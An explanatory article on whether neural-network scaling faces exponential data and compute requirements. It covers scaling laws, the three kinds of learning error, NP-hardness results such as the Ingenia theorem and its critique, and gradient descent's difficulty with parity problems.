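# Exponential data and training requirements, overfitting, and the limits of scaling neural networks

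## What grows exponentially, and the ideas needed to ask whether it matters

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples. Much of the recent progress in artificial intelligence has come from scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation with broadly the same methods. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 on an estimated 4 billion tokens, and GPT-4, released in 2023, on almost 13 trillion. A token is a word or word fragment, and four tokens make about three English words.

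Each further gain from scaling takes more data and compute than the last, and people often call this growth exponential. They use the word for several different things, one of which would make some tasks impossible on any budget. The others have accompanied rapid progress for years.

### How training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 3 if the model gave that token a probability of 1 in 20, and 0 if it gave it a probability of 1. The average loss over a large text measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.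 In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes log-perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing developers' models. No model can eliminate the loss entirely, because text is partly unpredictable.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of examples and works out, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves all the parameters a short way downhill,

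$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, and starts again with another batch. When the batches are small random samples of the data, the method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically used a refinement of SGD for 250,000 steps on batches of about half a million tokens. That comes to roughly 131 billion tokens from a collection of 23 billion, or nearly six epochs (an epoch is one full pass through the data).

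Low loss on the training text proves little by itself, since a model could reach it by memorising. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and measure the loss on this held-out data; Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million tokens. Generalisation is a model's performance on examples it did not see in training, and overfitting is fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Held-out loss also lets a developer compare models made years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss on one fixed held-out set at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

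In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. In the later reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* describes a version that scores answers automatically, typically in mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The classic scaling measurements concern pretraining, so they do not show how returns behave in the RL stage.

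A simple rule gives the cost of a pretraining run. Training compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a run costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide written at Google DeepMind, derives the 6 for the transformer, the design behind most language models. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Finding how the loss depends on that parameter costs 2 more. The last 2 go on finding how the loss depends on the inputs to the parameter's layer, which the earlier layers need for their own gradients. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training, must by this rule have processed some 290 billion tokens.

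The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which exceeds the rest only in very long texts (beyond about 64,000 tokens for a large model). In "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, only the parameters used for each token count.

The compute needed for a training run is thus proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so doubling both quadruples it. Compute does not grow exponentially in either quantity, although Our World in Data writes that models growing in data and parameters "require exponentially more computational resources".

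### Two worries about scaling

The first worry is that harder tasks will need more data or training time than anyone can supply. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that "AI models need exponentially growing training data to get linear performance improvements." Its author supposes that developers have already used a tenth of all books and web text, and concludes that the other nine tenths would bring only a small improvement. A commenter objected that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to parameters, data or compute, describe particular algorithms, and that better algorithms must be possible because people learn from far less text. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. That reply weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't answer the commenter's main point that a curve fitted to one method may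 not hold for the next.

The second worry is that gradient descent will fit the data without finding the rule behind it. Suppose a network is trained to multiply three-digit numbers on 10,000 of the 810,000 possible pairs. It could reach zero training loss by storing the 10,000 answers, without being able to multiply any other pair. Testing it on held-out pairs would reveal this. Those tests would be less useful for detecting a shortcut that works for every three-digit pair but fails on longer numbers, because the shortcut would work on the held-out pairs too. Results on ordinary text offer some reassurance. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell along with the loss on the kind of text used in training. But these tests still used prose, and a lower average loss does not show that a model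 has learned any particular rule.

### Three meanings of "exponential"

The work a task requires can be **exponential in problem size**. Suppose a task has size $d$, such as the number of input bits that might matter, and each additional bit doubles the work. The work is then proportional to $2^d$. For example, a learner that must find which subset of $d$ bits determines the answer, and can't tell when a guess is nearly correct, has $2^d$ candidates to consider. Gradient descent needs this kind of exponential work on some parity functions, which compute whether a chosen subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

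**Diminishing returns.** Here the task stays the same and the question is how much more input a better result needs. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. If irreducible loss is ignored, then

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C \propto \left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^{20}.$$

To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor $r$ with $r^{-0.05} = 1/2$, which gives $r = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Halving it again requires another factor of about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes $1/L$ as a measure of accuracy and points out that compute rises as its 20th power. This growth is polynomial because the variable is the base and the power is fixed, whereas in exponential growth, such as $2^d$, the variable is the exponent.

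Over a modest range, a power law with a tiny exponent is easy to confuse with a logarithmic curve, on which every equal step up in the score multiplies the compute by the same factor. For a tenfold increase in compute, $C^{-0.05}$ gives a loss of 0.891 times the old one, and the logarithmic approximation $1 - 0.05\ln C$ gives 0.885. Forethought cites OpenAI's chart of its o1 model, whose accuracy on a school mathematics competition rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Taken literally, this line means that the compute required grows exponentially with the score. But the score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the compute implied by the line is also limited, and the line does not show how much compute a larger problem would need.

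Forethought also notes that the curve bends away from a power law on a later scaling chart, from the "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). It takes this to mean that the compute needed to lower the loss grows faster than any polynomial. Irreducible loss could explain the bend without such rapid growth. If the loss is a power law plus a fixed floor $E$, it flattens as it nears $E$ and can't fall below it, but the compute needed to shrink the removable part, $L - E$, still grows only polynomially.

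**Growth over calendar time.** *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and about 10,000-fold growth in all. These figures describe the compute developers used, which is evidence of what they needed only to the extent that they could not have got the same results with less.

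The table sets the costs beside one another, together with the time that fivefold annual growth would take to supply each multiple.

| Change | Compute multiplied by | Years at five times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the loss, exponent −0.05 | $2^{20} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{6}$ | 8.6 |
| Raise $d$ from 0 to 30, cost $2^d$ | $2^{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 12.9 |
| Raise $d$ from 0 to 100, cost $2^d$ | $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 43 |

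A requirement that grows polynomially can still be large. For example, $d^{20}$ is larger than $2^d$ until $d$ reaches 144. The practical difference depends on how large the variable needs to get. Nobody needs to halve a model's loss a hundred times, and irreducible loss would prevent it, but problems with hundreds or thousands of relevant bits are ordinary.

The same point holds for absolute amounts of compute. A toy network of one million parameters uses about 6 million FLOP per training token. If it needed $2^{30}$ one-token examples, training would take around $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, far less than the $2 \times 10^{25}$ that Forethought gives for GPT-4. If it needed $2^{100}$ examples, training would take about 380 billion times GPT-4's compute.

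So growing computing budgets can make up for diminishing returns for a while. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the 10,000-fold increase in computation since 2020 would by itself lower the loss by 37 per cent. But if a problem of size $d$ takes $2^d$ computation, each year of fivefold growth adds only 2.3 to the size of problem within reach. The growth also cannot last for ever. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5 times a year, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter 2.5 times a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while supply grows two and a half times, their share of the world's new chips must double every year unless the runs last longer. Epoch AI nonetheless expects the present trends to continue through 2030.

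Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Forethought, using earlier Epoch AI estimates, puts its growth at about twelvefold a year, with fourfold growth in compute multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms. One objection is that such improvements lower the constant in front of the scaling law but don't change the exponent. This is mathematically correct, but a threefold reduction every year compounds, and at twelvefold growth the millionfold increase takes under six years rather than nearly nine. If a task requires compute that grows as $2^d$, twelvefold growth raises the largest feasible $d$ by only about 3.6 each year, so only a method that avoids the exponential would help much.

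How bad diminishing returns look also depends on the measure. A million times more compute might only halve the loss, from 6 to 3, but that narrows the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of about 400 equally likely tokens to 20. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 used roughly 70 times more compute, which lowers the loss by only about a fifth if the scaling exponent is −0.05. Yet Forethought itself describes those steps as very perceptible leaps, and adds that a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy. The scaling exponent alone therefore cannot show that further scaling isn't worthwhile.

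### Three ways learning can fail

A trained network can perform badly on new examples for three reasons, and theorists have a separate name for each. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as follows.

- **Approximation error:** no setting of the parameters gives the right answers. A network that can only draw straight lines cannot multiply two varying numbers.
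- **Optimisation error:** a good setting exists, but training does not find it. The network could multiply, and gradient descent stalls somewhere worse.
- **Statistical error:** the setting that training found suits the examples and fails elsewhere, as with the network that stored 10,000 products.

Write $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on new data. The expected loss of the trained network then obeys

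$$\text{expected loss} - \mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + 2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The first term is the gap between $\mathcal{L}^*$ and the best loss this type of network can achieve. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is the gap in training loss between the trained network and the best available one. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}}$ is the largest difference, over all networks of this type, between loss on the training sample and loss on new data (strictly, the average of that largest difference over possible samples). It counts twice because the two losses can differ both for the trained network and for the network it is compared with.

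Any of these terms can make training infeasible: a task may require too large a network, too many training steps or too many examples. Fitting the data without learning the rule is a problem of statistical error. A theorem that bounds one term doesn't bound the others, and Jiao and colleagues note that many analyses assume perfect optimisation. Such a theorem may show that a moderate number of examples is enough, even if gradient descent would need exponential time to train the network.

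Reducing each of the three errors also draws on the same budget. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that spending more time on exact optimisation means using either a smaller sample or a simpler family of functions. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice, getting the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute by training very large models and stopping well before convergence.

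In the classical account, a larger network can represent more, but it also has more ways to fit the sample by accident. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines overfitting as the region where the second effect outweighs the first. Jiao and colleagues explain that limits on the size of the weights can yield meaningful guarantees even when a network has more parameters than training examples, so parameter count is a poor test for overfitting.

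Several very different kinds of evidence bear on both worries. Proofs show what follows from assumptions that real training may not meet. Controlled experiments measure what happens in practice, usually at small scale. Engineering reports and developers' published training records cover the largest runs, but with less control over the causes. Estimates of the data supply, forecasting models and expert judgement help predict what comes next, and they depend on all the other evidence.

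## Proofs that learning is intractable in the worst case

The broadest argument against scaling is that learning is computationally intractable for any method, so better engineering would not help. It relies on NP-hardness, a concept from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

In this theory a problem is an endless family of questions of the same form, and each question is an instance. For example, an instance of the travelling-salesman problem is the question of whether any route through all the cities on a given list is within a given distance. A computer can quickly check a proposed route, but finding one that is short enough may take far longer, because the number of possible routes grows very rapidly as cities are added. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time,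 and the class P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP).

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how to translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer.

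If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. This worst-case result means that every such algorithm fails on some instances, but it does not show how common those instances are or whether they arise in practice. It also describes only how running time grows with input size, so it does not give the running time at any particular size.

### Fitting a small network

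In 1987 J. Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of a given neural network's weights makes it right on every example in a given set. The problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right. But Judd's hard cases used irregular networks whose number of hidden nodes (those between input and output) grew with the number of inputs. A year later Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that the problem remains hard even when the network is simple.

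Their network has $n$ binary inputs, two hidden nodes that each receive all the inputs, and one output node. Every node takes a weighted sum of what it receives and outputs one of two values, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. An instance is a list of $n$-bit strings, each labeled + or −. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds reproduces every label.

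The proof treats each example as a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube and each hidden node as a plane that cuts the space in two. Blum and Rivest started from the NP-complete set-splitting problem, which is to decide, given some items and a list of groups of them, whether the items can be divided into two teams so that no group falls entirely within one team. For each item, they placed a − at the corner whose only 1 is in that item's position. For each group, they placed a + at the corner with 1s in exactly its members' positions, and they placed another + at the origin.

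To fit these examples, at least one of the two planes must cut each − corner off from the origin, and neither may cut off a + corner. The items that a plane cuts off form a team. A plane that cut off every member of a group would also cut off the group's + corner, because that corner is the sum of the members' corners. A fit therefore exists exactly when a split does. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, for instance, one plane can cut off item 2 while the other cuts off items 1 and 3. Six further examples, in three added dimensions, rule out the other ways the output node could combine the two planes.

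Later work suggests that the general problem is even harder. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) proves that deciding whether any weights bring a network's total error below a given threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect the latter problem to lie outside NP.

Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters to low error. One reason is that the theorems fix the network in advance, whereas a developer can choose another. In an example from Blum and Rivest, the output node must give + when the two hidden nodes disagree. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But a single node can fit any examples that the network can fit, provided it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming trains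 that node in polynomial time. This works because the hidden nodes disagree when the product of their weighted sums is negative, and that product is itself a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. The single node needs many more inputs, about 5,000 instead of 100.

The question becomes trivial with enough hidden nodes, and the number needed depends on the number of examples. One plane can cut any single corner off a cube, so a network with a hidden node for every + example can reproduce any consistent set of labels, and its weights can be written down directly. Blum and Rivest also proved hardness for networks with as many as $n^2$ hidden nodes, where the output node must give + only if all the hidden nodes do. The hard training sets for those networks must contain more − examples than there are hidden nodes, since otherwise each node could cut off one − example.

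Extra size thus reduces optimisation error, though a network with one hidden node per example has only stored the examples.

### The claim that human-level AI is intractable

A more recent theorem concerns performance in new situations. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no method can feasibly learn human-level cognition from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any machine-learning method, present or future. They also assume that some algorithm generates human behaviour, so there is one for the engineer to find.

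Each situation $s$ is a string of up to $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$. The pairs of situations and behaviours come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, the engineer receives a number $K$ and a way of sampling from $\mathcal{D}$, and must produce a program of length at most $K$. Write $p_A$ for the chance that the program's algorithm $A$, in a freshly drawn situation, does something a person might do, and $g = |B_s|/|B|$ for the success rate of random guessing. The engineer's method must, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, produce an algorithm for which

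$$p_A \ge g + \epsilon(n).$$

$K$ is the memory available to store the program. Both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ need only be "non-negligible", which means at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. For example, with $n = 100$ and $d = 3$, an algorithm choosing between two behaviours need only be right 50.0001 per cent of the time, and the engineer need only find such an algorithm in one attempt in a million.

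The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of $n$-bit strings with one-bit labels, the task is to decide which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

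Now suppose that a fast method $M$ solved AI-by-Learning. We can treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set $K = k$, run $M$ on the samples many times, test each program it returns on fresh samples, and keep the most accurate one. If a perfect program exists, the program we keep will almost certainly beat guessing by a detectable margin. If none exists, it cannot, because $M$ may only return programs of length $K$ or less and none of those beats guessing. The kept program's accuracy would therefore settle Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such $M$ exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia theorem.

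They conclude from it that any AI system built in "the next few decades or so" will be at best a "decoy", which may look human-like but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They extend this conclusion to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind part by part, since a fast way of making and joining the parts would be a fast way of making the whole.

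### The gap in the proof

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. It is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The reduction therefore rules out only a method that succeeds on every such distribution. A method that learns well from human behaviour might still fail on the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case its existence would not produce a contradiction. The theorem establishes only that some easily computed functions are not feasibly learnable, which theorists have accepted since the 1980s.

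The same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines already learn. The mathematics does not change if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. A defender might answer that the photographs have a fixed size, while the theorem concerns inputs of growing size. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection, because telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale stays easy however large the image is.

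Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes very little. It admits structured data, such as chess moves that follow the rules and natural images with their layered structure, but also labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly recover from its output. The breadth of human thought does not justify treating $\mathcal{D}$ as arbitrary either, because people cannot learn arbitrary functions from examples, and a machine with the same limitation would be no less human-like.

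One obstacle to closing the gap with a better proof is that "human-like" has no mathematical definition. To translate a known hard problem into learning human behaviour, one must specify the distribution of that behaviour, and nobody has done so. It is also not enough to argue that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, since people need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become easier if the data includes the written steps. If the data leaves them out, the problem can become impossible for the uninteresting reason that the learner lacks information it needs, as when it must predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees.

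A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than another, but a learner can do very well on a particular problem if its bias suits that problem, as the bias of convolutional networks suits natural images. The bias that would suit human behaviour may be impossible to find, but no theorem shows this. Inductive bias becomes an obstacle once the proof concerns a specific distribution. It is not the error in the original proof, which covers learners of every kind.

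These objections also undermine the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty of building human-like AI. Perfect data makes the hypothetical engineer's task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is inevitable.

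*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Guerzhoy's workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from human origins. If people arose by physical processes, and no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language, then either P = NP or life on Earth was exponentially lucky. This argument counts against the view that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any route. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from samples of behaviour, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour.

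### Hard problems with easy instances

Guerzhoy compares the original mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general problem, satisfiability (SAT), is NP-complete. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to some variables satisfies a list of conditions. If every condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve the puzzle in polynomial time.

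Practical instances often have helpful structure of this kind, even when nobody can describe it as neatly. Gwern collects examples in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that complexity theory will keep AI weak. Programmers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and theorem proving. Researchers have found provably optimal travelling-salesman routes for up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible length.

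Gwern lists ways around a hardness theorem, including accepting an approximate answer, using an algorithm specialised for the expected inputs, and changing the problem. Approximation would not help against the Ingenia theorem, which already requires only that a learner do noticeably better than guessing. A learner specialised for human behaviour would help, because it does not need to succeed on arbitrary distributions.

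These successes do not show that typical instances are always easy. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, since a code that was secure only in the worst case would be useless. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

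Mathematics has the same gap between a general problem and its instances. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Dean and Naibo used this and related theorems to argue, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, that AI would not make it much easier to settle significant open questions, such as the Millennium Problems. They observed that automated successes so far had mostly come from brute-force search, which cannot by itself confirm that a statement holds for every whole number. They acknowledged that mathematicians work on particular statements, and that enough successes could make their argument obsolete.

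The June 2026 post from Computational Complexity describes recent advances in proofs that AI created or helped create, and raises the question of whether AI will change what theorists know about P versus NP. Such proofs do not conflict with the undecidability of the general problem, because each settles a single statement.

Under standard assumptions, worst-case theorems rule out one extreme hope for scaling, that some polynomial-time training method will learn every pattern a short, fast program could predict. A proof that scaling will fail on a particular task would have to specify where the examples come from and show that the training method in use cannot learn from them with a feasible amount of data and computation. Theorists have proved results of this kind for gradient descent on parity functions with random inputs.

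## Problems on which gradient descent needs exponential time

A parity problem starts with strings of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and a hidden subset $S$ of the positions. The correct answer for a string $x$ is the product of the bits in those positions,

$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their answers and must predict the answers for new strings. Partial knowledge of the subset is worthless. If $S$ has ten members and the learner has found nine of them, the tenth bit is still as likely to be +1 as −1, so predictions from the other nine are no better than coin tosses.

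### From perceptrons to back-propagation

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert classified problems by their order, which is roughly the smallest number of inputs that together give any information about the answer. Parity on $n$ bits has order $n$, and the simple networks of the time, called perceptrons, could not compute it. By the 1980s researchers could train networks with hidden layers by back-propagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer. Such networks can represent parity, but researchers did not yet know how long learning it would take.

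In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) measured this for two to eight bits. Their networks had $n$ inputs, $2n$ hidden nodes and one output. They cycled through all $2^n$ strings until the network was right on every one. They searched for the best training settings at each size, with 10,000 runs per setting for the smaller networks.

| Bits ($n$) | Average training time, in strings shown | Time divided by $4^n$ |
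|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 265 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| 7 | about 100,000 | 6.1 |
| 8 | about 500,000 | 7.6 |

Training time grew roughly as $4^n$, because each added bit doubled the number of strings and roughly doubled the number of passes through them. Tesauro and Janssens did not tune the settings for seven and eight bits, and estimated that those two times could be off by up to 50 per cent. They also warned that eight bits is a weak basis for extrapolation. If the trend did continue, learning 30-bit parity would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, a small fraction of GPT-4's training compute. Learning 40-bit parity would take around 6,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

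Quickprop, a faster variant of back-propagation, sped up learning only by a constant factor. According to a benchmark file in the online archive ibiblio, it learned eight-bit parity in about 172 passes, where Tesauro and Janssens had needed about 2,000, but the number of passes still roughly doubled with each added bit. Tesauro and Janssens concluded that high-order problems were "effectively intractable" for back-propagation, and they called for a theory to explain the growth.

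### Why the gradient carries so little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a short explanation in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Suppose the true rule $h$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates. Let $F_h(w)$ be the expected loss of a network with parameters $w$ when $h$ is the true rule. Gradient descent can find $h$ only if the gradient $\nabla F_h(w)$ differs noticeably from one candidate to the next.

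Write $f_w(x)$ for the network's output and $g(x)$ for the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. With squared loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[f_w(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so only the second term contains information about the rule. It measures how strongly $h$ correlates with each slope $g_j$.

Now suppose that the candidates are mutually uncorrelated, so that $\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)h'(x)] = 0$ for any two of them. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a vector's components along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its own squared length. For candidates that take the values ±1, this means

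$$\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g_j(x)]\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2].$$

A slope can correlate strongly with a few candidates or weakly with many, but its average squared correlation is at most $\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2]/|\mathcal{H}|$. Adding this up over all the parameters, and writing $G^2$ for the expected squared length of $g$, gives a bound on how much the gradient varies between candidates:

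$$\text{Var}_h\left(\nabla F_h(w)\right) \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

Parities satisfy the condition because multiplying two different parities cancels the bits they share and leaves the parity of the bits that appear in only one, which is +1 exactly as often as −1. Since $d$ bits have $2^d$ subsets, the variance is at most $G^2/2^d$. For $d = 30$, the gradient is typically within $G/32{,}768$ of a vector that doesn't depend on which parity is correct. For $d = 100$, this bound is about $G/10^{15}$.

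The proof does not depend on the network's design. A deeper or wider network could avoid the bound only if $G$ grew exponentially.

This theorem describes the gradient at one setting of the parameters, averaged over all possible inputs. To prove that a whole training run fails, theorists also assume that each gradient contains a small error, which can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error. The number of steps needed is then exponential in $d$. Sampling usually adds a much larger error. An average over $B$ random examples has noise of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$, so $B$ must approach $2^d$ before the average clearly distinguishes one parity from another.

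To test this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose random subsets and trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They used hinge loss, which penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ rose, and at around $d = 30$ the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. A layer with little more than $3d/2$ units can represent any parity, so the network was large enough, and the failure was what the opening section calls optimisation error.

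The problem extends beyond parities. The same paper gives a similar bound for rules that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of the inputs, when the inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian.

The failure can occur without bad local minima, which are settings from which every small change makes the loss worse. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent any parity. They proved that every local minimum is a global one, provided its weights are as small as they can be for the function they represent. Training can still slow down at saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but can be lowered by moving in some direction. Near a half-learned parity on $n$ bits, moving a distance $\epsilon$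 lowers the loss by roughly $\epsilon^{n/2}$ at best. With $n = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is on the order of $10^{-15}$.

### Statistical queries and sparse parities

The older theory behind these results is Michael Kearns's statistical-query model. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), its main purpose was to make it easier to design learning algorithms that tolerate random errors in the labels. The learner in this model never sees an individual example. It chooses a function $\phi$ of an example and its label, and receives a value $v$ close to the average of $\phi$ over all examples:

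$$|v - \mathbb{E}[\phi]| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. Gradient descent fits this description when its gradients are approximate averages.

A natural query for a parity problem measures how well a guessed subset $S'$ predicts the labels. The correlation is 1 if $S' = S$ and exactly 0 otherwise, so a guess with nine of the ten bits right gives the same correlation as a guess with none. In effect, the learner must try one subset after another.

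The number of subsets depends on how many bits matter. In a sparse parity, only a small number $k$ of the $n$ bits matter. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 subsets of size three and about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ of size ten. Theorists write the computation needed for learning as $n^{\Omega(k)}$, meaning it grows at least as fast as $n$ raised to some constant multiple of $k$. If $k$ is fixed, this is polynomial in $n$, though possibly with a very high power. It becomes exponential when $k$ grows in proportion to $n$.

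A few dozen random examples are enough to identify the subset. Each label supplies at most one bit, and there are $1.7 \times 10^{13}$, or about $2^{44}$, possible subsets of ten, so at least 44 examples are needed. With 64 random examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that fit all of them is about $10^{-6}$. Yet finding the subset from statistical queries could take trillions of steps.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary SGD comes to the statistical-query limit. They trained many kinds of network, none designed to favor functions of only a few bits, on parities of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30. For every combination, at least one learning rate (step size) solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, at most a power of $n$ proportional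 to $k$.

The loss stayed flat for most of each run and then dropped suddenly. The timing of the drop does not fit random search, although the drop itself looks like a lucky hit. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million trials of one setup. Repeated runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even when the training examples differed.

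They traced the progress to a small difference in the gradient. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the slopes for the relevant bits exceed those for the irrelevant bits by about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. SGD gradually amplifies this difference until the relevant bits dominate. Detecting the difference takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. For $n = 100$, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 examples when $k = 3$ and $10^{18}$ when $k = 10$.

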